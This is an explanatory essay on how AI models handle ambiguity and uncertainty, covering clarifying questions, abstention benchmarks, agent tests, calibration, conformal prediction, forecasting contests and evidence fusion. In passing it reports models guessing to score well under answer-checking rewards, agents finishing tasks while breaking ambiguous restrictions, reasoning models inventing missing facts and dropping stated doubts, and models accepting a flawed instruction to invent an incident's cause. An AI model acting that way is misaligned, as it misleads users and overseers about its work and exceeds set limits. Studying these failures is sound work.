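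*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the same trade-off. A simulated user has a hidden meaning, and the model can ask questions in its own words before it answers. It earns one point for identifying the right meaning, but loses part of that point for every word it writes and for unhelpful questions, such as those asked after the meaning is already clear. The researchers compare its score with that of a planning program that works from a list of the possible meanings and the questions that would separate them. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how efficiently they reached the answer and when they stopped asking. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming tasks, also found that excess questions can waste users' effort without improving the result, partly because the replies give the model irrelevant material to process.

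A model that doesn't notice a second reading of a question in effect gives that reading zero probability, so it won't ask which reading was meant, however much harm a wrong guess would do.

### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

People often fail to notice ambiguity in their own questions. In 2020 Sewon Min and colleagues published AmbigQA, a set of questions drawn from real Google searches, and found that more than half of them had several plausible answers. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most of the people who typed such questions presumably had only one meaning in mind.

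Early LLMs were poor at listing the possible readings of an ambiguous sentence. In 2023 Alisa Liu and colleagues published AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 examples in which an ambiguous sentence may or may not imply another, depending on how one reads it. When GPT-4 wrote out the possible readings, human raters judged 32 percent of them correct, compared with 90 percent of the readings included in the dataset.

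More recent models are better at detecting ambiguity than at acting on it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80 percent, but they also flagged many clear ones. When the models were asked the questions themselves, over 95 percent of replies typically contained an answer. Even the models most inclined to ask a clarifying question did so for only about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often.

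The models also differed from people in the kind of ambiguity they identified. People often said that a question's scope was unclear. For example, the answer to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be a continent, a front or a single battle. The models tended to miss this and instead point to names that several people or things share.

This test probably makes the models look worse than they are. All of them were at least a year old, and the researchers had told them to answer the question. A wrong guess about a film also does very little harm, so by the rule above a model should often just guess. The researchers sorted replies into answers, refusals and clarifying questions, with no separate category for answers that state an assumption. An answer such as "Aileen Quinn, in the 1982 film" takes no more of the user's time than a bare name and shows her which reading the model picked.

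### Why training favours an answer

People who rate replies during tuning usually find an answer more helpful than a clarifying question, so tuning makes models more likely to answer. Su and Cardie think this is why models that can detect ambiguity rarely mention it.

For mathematics and programming, developers also use automatic checks that reward a model when its final answer is correct. Suppose a question has two readings, the answer key covers only one, and the model has a 60 percent chance of picking that one (another invented number). If a correct answer scores one point, guessing scores 0.6 points on average, and asking which reading is meant scores zero. A wrong answer also scores zero, so even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right has a higher average score than asking.

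*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this effect. The researchers tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that nobody could properly answer as written, along with answerable ones for comparison. One question was how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. The researchers also deleted the facts needed to solve standard mathematics and science problems. A model passed if it asked for the missing information, said it did not know or pointed out the problem.

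Two models trained to reason at length before answering did worse than the ordinary models they were built from, by 24 percent on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its handling of unanswerable ones stayed the same or got worse. Sometimes the model's written reasoning included a doubt that its final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, which had internal signs of whether a problem was solvable, but their answers didn't indicate when it wasn't.

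Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one model, Tülu 3, at successive stages of its training. Learning from sample answers and from preferences between replies mostly made it better at declining to answer when it should, except when the details of a problem were missing. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, made it worse. At least for this model, the evidence of harm is therefore stronger for automatic answer-checking than for preference ratings.

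Organisations can change some of this behaviour without retraining the model they use. When the researchers added standing instructions describing when not to answer, both ordinary and reasoning models declined unanswerable questions more often, without a significant increase in needless refusals. However, the researchers doubted that this would fix the underlying weakness. They tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o and o1, and did not give people the same test.

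### Agents that guess and carry on

A wrong guess matters more when the model is acting as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps using other software. A chat user can correct a misunderstanding in the next message, but an agent may have changed many files before the user can reply. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder, and rewrote the instructions for each in six ways, making the goal, the background information or the restrictions either ambiguous or absent. In one task, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary.

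The tests covered five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, across 20,160 runs. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that pass a model its instructions and run its tools.

| What the instructions left unclear | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
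| Background ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Background missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The results for unclear goals partly reflect how the researchers ran the test. They scored every run against the original task, so an agent that chose another legitimate reading failed. Agents that asked a question got no reply and usually failed too. The researchers estimated that replies would have raised success with ambiguous goals only from 25.0 to 31.6 percent, because agents seldom asked.

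The results for ambiguous restrictions are more worrying. Agents finished the task almost as often as they did with clear instructions, but broke the restrictions more than half the time. A user who looked only at the finished work might not notice. The result for missing restrictions is weaker evidence about judgement, because nobody can be expected to follow a rule they were never given.

Agents asked for clarification in 26.6 percent of the runs with unclear instructions when they used a harness called NullClaw. The same five models asked in only 8.5 to 10.7 percent of such runs with the other three harnesses. How often an agent asks therefore depends partly on the harness, the software around the model, which developers can change. Performance on clear instructions was also a poor guide to performance on unclear ones. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates when the instructions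 were complete and the lowest, on average, when they weren't.

Asking more often would help only if the questions were good. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) tested models on ambiguous programming requirements and found that even advanced ones struggled to ask useful questions. More reasoning could improve their code but did not reliably improve their questions. Neither test included human programmers, so they do not show whether a contractor with the same instructions would have asked more or better questions.

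### Ambiguous management briefs

An experiment on business decisions looked at what happens when somebody does answer the model's questions. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, wrote 30 management briefs and put three kinds of problem in each, from a list of four:

- Contextual uncertainty: the brief leaves out important facts or depends on events that nobody can predict.
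- Definition imprecision: the brief uses a vague term, such as "highly effective".
- Knowledge inconsistency: goals, rules or actual practice conflict.
- Linguistic imprecision: the wording has more than one reading.

Strictly speaking, ambiguity refers only to imprecise language. For example, an instruction to review "all new and under-performing channels" could mean channels that are both new and under-performing, or all channels that are either.

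Four models identified between 83 and 96 percent of the problems, but random choices would have scored 75 percent. The researchers had given the models a list of the problem types, with examples, and told them to name exactly three per brief. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four, named the right three types in 26 of the 30 briefs, and DeepSeek 3.2 did so in 15. All four were very good at spotting vague terms and conflicts. They were worse at spotting strict ambiguity, where GPT-5.1 missed over a third of the cases and DeepSeek nearly half. Three management academics who checked 15 of the briefs were right 80 to 93 percent of the time, but their task was somewhat different, so the comparison is only rough.

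The academics then answered Gemini's clarifying questions, and the researchers used the answers to write clearer versions of each brief. Gemini made a decision from each version, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the decisions from 1 to 5. The average score for following the brief's constraints rose from 3.15 with all three problems present to 4.53 with none. Scores for the reasoning and for whether an experienced executive would agree also improved. Some of the gain in following constraints is almost automatic, because a model can follow a constraint more easily once the brief states it.

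Clarifying the brief made no significant difference to how practical the plans looked. Gemini produced detailed, usable plans from both clear and unclear briefs, so a manager could not tell from the plan that the model had guessed what she wanted. The scores are also uncertain, because sixteen working managers who rated ten of the decisions gave an average of 4.58, against Claude's 3.53, and agreed little with one another.

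In one brief, a company's rules forbade features that make users emotionally dependent on its AI companion, but an investor wanted people to use the product as much as possible. Gemini recommended "Ethical Guardrails" both before and after clarification. The clarifying questions were useful only because the answers gave it better reasons for the same choice.

Clarification also relies on the person giving a sensible answer. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model goes along with a user's mistaken view. To test for it, Ozturk Birim and colleagues put a flawed instruction into each of three clarified briefs. The first, for a product meant to relieve global loneliness, defined "broad market adoption" as 100 users in the first month. Another told the model to move half of bottle buyers over to tubes without losing any bottle sales. The last told it to invent a cause for an incident so that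 a report would be ready in time.

The models accepted the flawed instruction in five of the 12 responses, pointed out the problem but tried to comply in one, and openly challenged it in six. Claude challenged all three instructions. DeepSeek accepted all three, and its response to the incident included firing an entire night shift. With only one brief for each kind of flaw, these counts are too small to give a reliable rate for any model. The target of 100 users is also a questionable test, because a company may give a vague term an odd definition if it likes.

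### When the model settles a disputed meaning

Clarifying questions work best when somebody has a single meaning in mind, which is often not the case for a term like "hate speech". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when an LLM is given a term with several legitimate readings and returns only one, bypassing the discussion through which people usually work out what such terms mean.

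People and institutions also choose one reading when several are possible. A librarian has to decide whether a book depicts "sex acts", and a court has to reach a verdict. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept this and agree that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful, but they give three reasons for treating LLMs differently. First, LLMs are cheap and always available, so one model's preferred reading can spread across a huge number of decisions. Second, people may treat a model's polished reply as the final answer, whereas they would think about another person's reply or argue with it. Third, when an institution settles a meaning, people can usually find out who decided and why, and can challenge the decision.

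The problem is older than LLMs, though the point about scale is sound. Gur-Arieh and colleagues themselves describe how American law school rankings gave applicants a ready-made meaning of "best". Before the rankings, many applicants had worked out their own meaning by visiting schools and comparing what they stood for. The researchers say only that people "perhaps" defer more to a model than to a human adviser, and it would take experiments to find out.

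The lack of a procedure is their best reason, but how strong it is depends on what the model replaces. A platform that swaps a published appeals process for an LLM's labels takes away people's way to object. A manager who reads CVs alone and decides who is "qualified" may never have explained her choice to anyone. An LLM that ranked the same CVs would take away much less, and might leave a written record.

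Courts have such procedures, and some American judges have begun to consult LLMs. Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT in *Snell*, an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". He described what he had done in a signed opinion, so the usual safeguards still applied, since lawyers could criticise it and later judges could reject it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the model said installing the trampoline could be considered landscaping, but reached the opposite conclusion when prompted differently, again with a tidy explanation. "Landscaping" might mean making land look better, looking after its plants or altering the site more generally. A judge would normally compare these definitions and give reasons for preferring one. Someone who sees only a single confident reply can't tell from it that there were definitions to compare.

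One reversal does not show how often rewording changes the result. In larger experiments, reported in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the legal scholar Jonathan Choi found that models' interpretations were highly sensitive to the phrasing of the question. If rewording can change the answer, a judge can try different prompts until one produces the result he wants. This resembles "dictionary shopping", in which a judge looks for the dictionary that supports his preferred result, a practice that supporters of LLMs in court hope the models will end.

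This doesn't prove that judges are more consistent. The 208 federal judges who read identical cases proposed very different sentences, and judges also disagree about what words mean. To find out which is steadier, researchers would need to give judges and models the same questions about disputed terms, worded in several ways. Some uses of models carry less risk. Judge Joshua Deahl, of the District of Columbia's appeals court, asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat would harm it. He wanted to check what is common knowledge, which a survey could also test.

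A model's sensitivity to wording can help people find ambiguity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation process in which a model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system flags the case as borderline and sends it to the people responsible for the policy, who may need to rewrite the policy. The method will miss a disputed term that the model reads the same way every time, but a different model may read it differently. When another group had several models apply the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its own models, the models disagreed in 85 percent of the scenarios about what counts as benefiting humanity.

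## Putting a number on uncertainty

Applying the rule for when to ask a clarifying question requires an estimate of the chance that the most likely reading is wrong. The doctor also needs to estimate the chance that her patient will collapse if he stays on the ward. An estimate of 50 percent could mean that he really is as likely to collapse as not, or that whoever produced it knows very little about patients like him. Machine-learning researchers have developed ways to tell these situations apart and to check whether such estimates are reliable.

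### Two reasons to be unsure

Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the case itself, and a better model could not remove it. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) lists ambiguous inputs and conflicting annotations as sources of it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more training data could reduce it. In an example from *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), the question "Who won the championship in 2024?" would leave anyone unsure, because it doesn't name the championship. A precise question about an obscure fact leaves only people who lack the relevant knowledge unsure.

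Researchers often call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible, which is slightly misleading. Retraining the model won't reveal what the nurse meant by "stable", but phoning her will. The type of uncertainty determines whether the hospital needs more information about this patient or a better model.

The usual way to separate the two uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …). Certainty has an entropy of 0, a 90/10 split has 0.47 bits, and an even split between two outcomes has 1 bit.

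Researchers train several models and give them all the same case. The entropy of the models' average prediction is the total uncertainty. Researchers then calculate the entropy of each model's own prediction and average those figures, which gives the expected entropy, or aleatoric part. The remainder is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. It measures how much the models disagree, and it is the epistemic part:

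total uncertainty = expected entropy + mutual information

Suppose that two models each estimate the chance that the patient will collapse.

| The two estimates | Average | Total | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

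The average is 50 percent in both cases, but for different reasons. When both models give 50 percent, both predictions are uncertain, and another blood test would probably help more than another model. When one gives 100 percent and the other gives 0, one of these certain predictions must be wrong, and the hospital should find out which.

The split is only as reliable as the set of models used to calculate it. If both models were trained on the same records, and those records included nobody with this patient's rare disease, both might give 50 percent. The calculation would then classify uncertainty caused by missing data as aleatoric. If both gave 100 percent and were wrong, the calculated total uncertainty would be zero.

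Training several LLMs for this purpose would be extremely expensive. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) describes a cheaper method, which varies the question instead of the model. The LLM answers several clarified versions of the question, each naming a particular championship, for example. Disagreement between the answers to different versions now measures aleatoric uncertainty, because only the interpretation of the question changes. Any uncertainty that remains in answering a single version counts as epistemic.

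*From Answers to Interpretations* argues that answers are a poor guide to ambiguity because they also depend on the information the model has. A model that lacks information about sport in 2024 might give a different winner for every version of a question. Two readings of a question can also happen to share an answer. The paper proposes estimating uncertainty from the possible interpretations, without generating answers, and reports that this detects ambiguity better and needs much less computing.

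### Checking the numbers against what happened

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she rates as 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Likewise, a model that answers questions is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right.

Researchers use two main measures. To calculate the expected calibration error, they group predictions with similar probabilities and find the gap in each group between the average prediction and how often the event happened. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better on both, and someone who always says 50 percent gets a Brier score of 0.25.

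Suppose three of ten patients collapsed. Tool A had given each patient a 30 percent chance of collapsing. Tool B had given 80 percent to each of the three who collapsed and 10 percent to each of the other seven.

- Tool A's calibration error is 0, because it predicted 30 percent and 30 percent collapsed. Its Brier score is (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21.
- Tool B's calibration error is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.13. Its Brier score is (3 × 0.2² + 7 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.019.

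Tool A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every patient the same number, so it is useless for deciding who should get a bed. Tool B is somewhat underconfident but distinguishes between patients. Good calibration alone therefore doesn't show good judgement, and a developer who advertises only a low calibration error leaves out important information about how well the tool distinguishes between cases.

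The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is q and a forecaster reports p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Both exaggerating her confidence and hedging would therefore make her expected score worse.

### Getting a number out of an LLM

An LLM already calculates a probability for every fragment of text it produces. Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole answer, so an answer made of two fragments with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.72. But this is the probability that the model would produce those exact words, not the probability that they are true. It tends to fall as answers get longer, and when the same answer can be worded in many ways, each wording gets only part of the probability.

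A user can instead ask the model how confident it is. This is possible even when the company that runs the model doesn't reveal its token probabilities, the probabilities the model assigns to each fragment of text. But the stated percentage is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that it reflects how the model arrived at the answer. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025) found that 12 models of the GPT-4o generation and earlier stated an average confidence of 76.1 percent when they were right and 74.4 percent when they were wrong.

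Another option is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. LLMs usually choose each fragment of text partly at random, so a model with no strong tendency towards one answer will give different ones. Counting is easy for multiple-choice questions but harder for sentences, because two sentences can mean the same thing without sharing a word.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues addressed this in a 2024 paper in *Nature* with a measure called semantic entropy. Their method has three steps:

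1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model checks.
3. Add up the probability of each group and calculate the entropy across groups instead of across wordings.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times who played Annie in the 1982 film. The model replies "Aileen Quinn" four times, "It was Aileen Quinn" three times and "Aileen Quinn played her" twice, and gives another name once. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.85 bits, which suggests serious doubt. Grouping the replies by meaning gives nine for Quinn and one for the other name, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

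Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect arbitrary errors, where the model would give a different answer if asked again. It can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If the training text repeated a false claim often enough, all ten answers might contain it, and the semantic entropy would be zero.

### Confidence in the wrong question

An ambiguous question causes the same problem even when the training text contains no false claim. If a model interprets the nurse's "stable" as "in no danger" in all ten samples, its answers will agree and its semantic entropy will be low, even though it never accounted for the other meaning.

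*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared confidence measures on ordinary and ambiguous questions. Measures based on token probabilities or on agreement between samples showed less uncertainty for answers to ambiguous questions than for plainly wrong answers. The models often stuck to one reading of an ambiguous question. They could also give a reply that fitted several readings, which gets a high probability because it is so general. Stated confidence did better for some models, which suggests that the more capable ones can recognise an unclear question without being told to look for it.

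The measures also overstate uncertainty when a question has several correct answers. A well-informed model asked to name a river in France may name a different one each time. *Why Don't You Know?* found that this variety raised the uncertainty scores of correct answers, making them harder to tell from incorrect ones. Disagreement between samples is therefore weak evidence of error unless the question has only one right answer.

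*Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, cites earlier work showing that methods for estimating total uncertainty become significantly less reliable when queries are ambiguous. These methods include the ones above, as well as asking another LLM to judge the answer and reading the model's internal state. A partial remedy is to check first whether the question is ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding this information made uncertainty scores better at predicting errors. The method needs training questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear, and the researchers tested it only in English.

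These results matter for any hospital that plans to have a model handle the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a doctor. The note that says "stable" might never reach the doctor. A separate check for ambiguity would be safer than a stricter confidence threshold, because a case to which the model assigns full confidence will pass any threshold that doesn't reject everything.

### A list of answers with a guarantee

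Conformal prediction, which the mathematician Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, replaces a model's single answer with a list of answers and guarantees how often the list will contain the right one. It doesn't require the model's confidence to be well calibrated.

Suppose a hospital wants a model's list of possible diagnoses to include the correct one at least 90 percent of the time. It takes 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows and whose records were not used to train the model. For each patient, it calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as its cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the list for a new patient includes every diagnosis with an error score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15 percent. If the model assigns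 60 percent to pneumonia, 25 percent to heart failure, 10 percent to a blood clot and 5 percent to everything else, the list is pneumonia and heart failure.

The guarantee works because, if the new patient is like the 99 earlier ones, the error score of his true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being at or below the 90th-lowest score, in which case the diagnosis is on the list. This holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model produces long lists that a doctor would soon notice were useless.

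However, the 90 percent is an average over all patients. If nine in ten patients have common illnesses and the list is right for 94 percent of them, it can be right for only 54 percent of patients with rare illnesses and still meet the target. The hospital might need to calculate a separate cut-off for patients with rare illnesses.

The guarantee also fails when new cases differ from the ones used to set the cut-off. If the hospital chose its 99 patients in summer and then a flu epidemic began, a new patient's score would no longer be equally likely to fall in any position among the original 99. If 30 percent of new patients had scores above 0.85, the list would leave out the right diagnosis for 30 percent of them instead of 10 percent. The hospital would find this out only by comparing the lists with later diagnoses, and could then set a new cut-off with more recent patients.

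Vague terms and conflicts of values raise a more basic difficulty, because the hospital needs a correct answer for each of the 99 earlier cases. If the question is whether a decline was "severe", the recorded answer is some doctor's opinion, so the list is guaranteed to include what that doctor would probably have said. This could help predict her decisions, but they may still be wrong.

### Why models guess

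Models might signal doubt more honestly if developers rewarded them for it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual training and evaluation methods reward guessing instead. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which uses such methods.

Hallucinations are plausible but false statements, such as references to articles that don't exist. Kalai and colleagues trace them first to a model's initial training on text. A model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones will generate some false ones. Many facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If the training text gives a person's birthday only once or not at all, the model can't work it out from other people's birthdays.

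An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), argued that a model that predicts text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. "Calibrated" here refers to the probabilities that the model gives to pieces of text. Developers can still tune a system built on such a model to say that it doesn't know, so not every such system has to give false answers.

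Kalai and colleagues blame grading for how rarely AI systems express uncertainty. Most benchmarks give no credit for answering "I don't know", so they reward guessing, as automatic answer-checking does in training. Developers want their models to rank high on leaderboards, so they produce models that guess, like students in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

They propose changing the scoring of the benchmarks that developers already compete on. They think that adding separate tests for hallucination would achieve little while the main leaderboards continued to reward guessing. The instructions for each question would state a confidence threshold t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. A model that is 60 percent sure would then lose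 0.6 points on average by answering, since 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, while a model that is 80 percent sure would gain 0.2.

The reasoning about incentives is sound, and it fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that Tülu 3 became worse at declining to answer after training that rewarded checkable answers. But it doesn't establish how much of the problem comes from grading. A penalty also works only if the model can detect when it is likely to be wrong, so it would do little for ambiguous questions where the model has identified only one reading.

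### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments compare forecasts with what happens, using scoring rules that reward people for stating the probabilities they actually believe. They also test judgement on questions where forecasters must estimate the odds themselves. The strongest human competitors are superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events.

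The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the benchmark generates "dataset" questions automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and takes "market" questions from websites where people bet on or forecast events. The events haven't happened when the models make their forecasts, so the answers can't have been in the training data.

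Superforecasters clearly outperformed LLMs in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model in the sample. The institute projected that LLMs would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test because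 they often concern one-off events, whereas dataset questions favour a machine that can look up many numbers.

"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data can't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that the two are equally accurate. The institute warned that the comparison relies on superforecasts from 2024 and on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of later questions, which becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

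Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* puts more emphasis on this weakness. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its complaint is reasonable. The 2024 participants worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

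*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, calculates how a forecaster would score by simply submitting the market price given in the question. ForecastBench converts the adjusted Brier score into an index from 0 to 100 with the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier), so always answering 50 percent scores 50. Copying the market price would score 70.93. Superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher than that, and Cassi's system scored 5.67 points higher. Of the 527 entries with enough results to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than always answering 50 percent.

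Most AI entries would therefore have done better by copying the price exactly. But the superforecasters had seen the prices too, and at least one referred to them when explaining a forecast. Only 57 of their market questions had been resolved by August 2026, all from a single round with 39 participants. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found no entry, including the superforecasters, that demonstrably beat the price. So there is little evidence that the best machine or the best people add much to a crowd's estimate on market questions.

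Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids relying on old human forecasts by recruiting people for each season. In its spring 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions that were also put to AI systems, or bots. According to Metaculus, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, and the bots could not see their forecasts. The organisers combined the professionals' predictions into one team forecast and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on other questions.

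For a yes-or-no question, the team score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability the bots gave the actual outcome and the probability the professionals gave it. A negative score means the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots' average was −20.03, equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability about 18 percent lower than the professionals did. In spring 2026 it was −1.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the following season, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance.

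These contests answer much of Good Judgment's complaint, because the professionals worked together and their forecasts were new. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's earlier reports of a large human lead, but that lead was gone by spring. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Combining the bots without selecting among them did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the professionals.

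AI did better still in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the seasonal cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot and estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

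The cup is weaker evidence than the team contests, because its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world and one winner may have been lucky. Its questions also cover only about four months. Yann Riviere, who forecasts for the AI start-up Mantic, thinks people are still better at predicting events years ahead, but nobody has been able to test this properly because good AI forecasters are too new.

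Together, these results make it hard to argue that only people can estimate the odds of an uncertain event well, though they don't show that machines do it in the same way. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, argues that AI's judgement is still generally worse than people's because it lacks their experience of how things tend to go. He has come to think this matters less, because people often rely on judgement when a full analysis would take too long, while an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour.

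Decisions usually need conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen under each option. The doctor wants to know how likely the patient is to collapse if she leaves him on the ward, and how likely if she moves him to intensive care. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute believed that AI was still behind the top superforecasters, but they were still working on a better test. Even an accurate conditional forecast could mislead the doctor. Patients in intensive care may die more often than patients on the ward because doctors send the sickest ones there. A system that had learned only this pattern could predict deaths correctly and still give her a reason to keep the patient on the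 ward.

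## Weighing sources that contradict each other

When a nurse's note is reassuring but the monitor's readings are worrying, a doctor needs a single estimate of how ill the patient is. Probability theory gives an exact method for combining the two sources if she knows how reliable each one is.

### Multiplying the odds

The method is Bayes' rule, which is simplest to write with odds. Odds are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't, so a probability of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The doctor starts with her prior odds, her estimate before looking at either source, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each source. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that source's evidence if the patient is going to collapse, divided by the probability of seeing it if he isn't.

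final odds = prior odds × ratio for the note × ratio for the vital signs

Suppose that 20 percent of patients like him collapse, which is odds of 0.25 (all figures here are invented). Nurses write reassuring notes about 20 percent of the patients who later collapse and 60 percent of those who don't, so the note multiplies the odds of collapse by 1/3. Vital signs like his are six times as common among patients who later collapse, so they multiply the odds by 6. The final odds are 0.25 × 1/3 × 6 = 0.5, or a probability of 33 percent.

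The doctor then learns that the nurse wrote the note hours before the decline began. If the note is too old to count, its ratio is 1, and the odds become 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, a probability of 60 percent. The doctor's estimate has nearly doubled because of the note's age, with no new information about the patient.

Whether this changes her decision depends on the hospital's threshold. If the threshold is 25 percent, this patient goes to intensive care either way, but if it is 50 percent, the decision depends on the age of the note.

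With Bayes' rule, the doctor can use both sources without choosing which one to believe. The monitor outweighs the note here, but the note still keeps the estimate well below 60 percent. The order of the sources doesn't matter, since 1/3 × 6 equals 6 × 1/3.

### What breaks the sum

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the sources are independent, meaning that they don't share errors. Suppose the patient's file contains a second reassuring note. If another nurse examined him separately, her note also has a ratio of 1/3, and his risk falls from 33 to 14 percent. If she copied the first note, his risk is still 33 percent. In a hospital with a 25 percent threshold, a doctor who mistook the copy for a second opinion would wrongly leave him on the ward.

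Many sources are only partly independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for numerical estimates whose errors follow a bell curve and are equally large on average. If the errors of each pair of sources have a correlation of ρ, then k sources provide as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation in a panel of ten LLMs that judged the work of other AI systems. It averaged 0.21, which makes the ten judges equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent ones. By the same formula, adding more judges with that correlation could never make the panel equivalent to more than about five. The correlation was even higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. A hospital that asks three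 companies' models about a patient may therefore get much less than three independent opinions.

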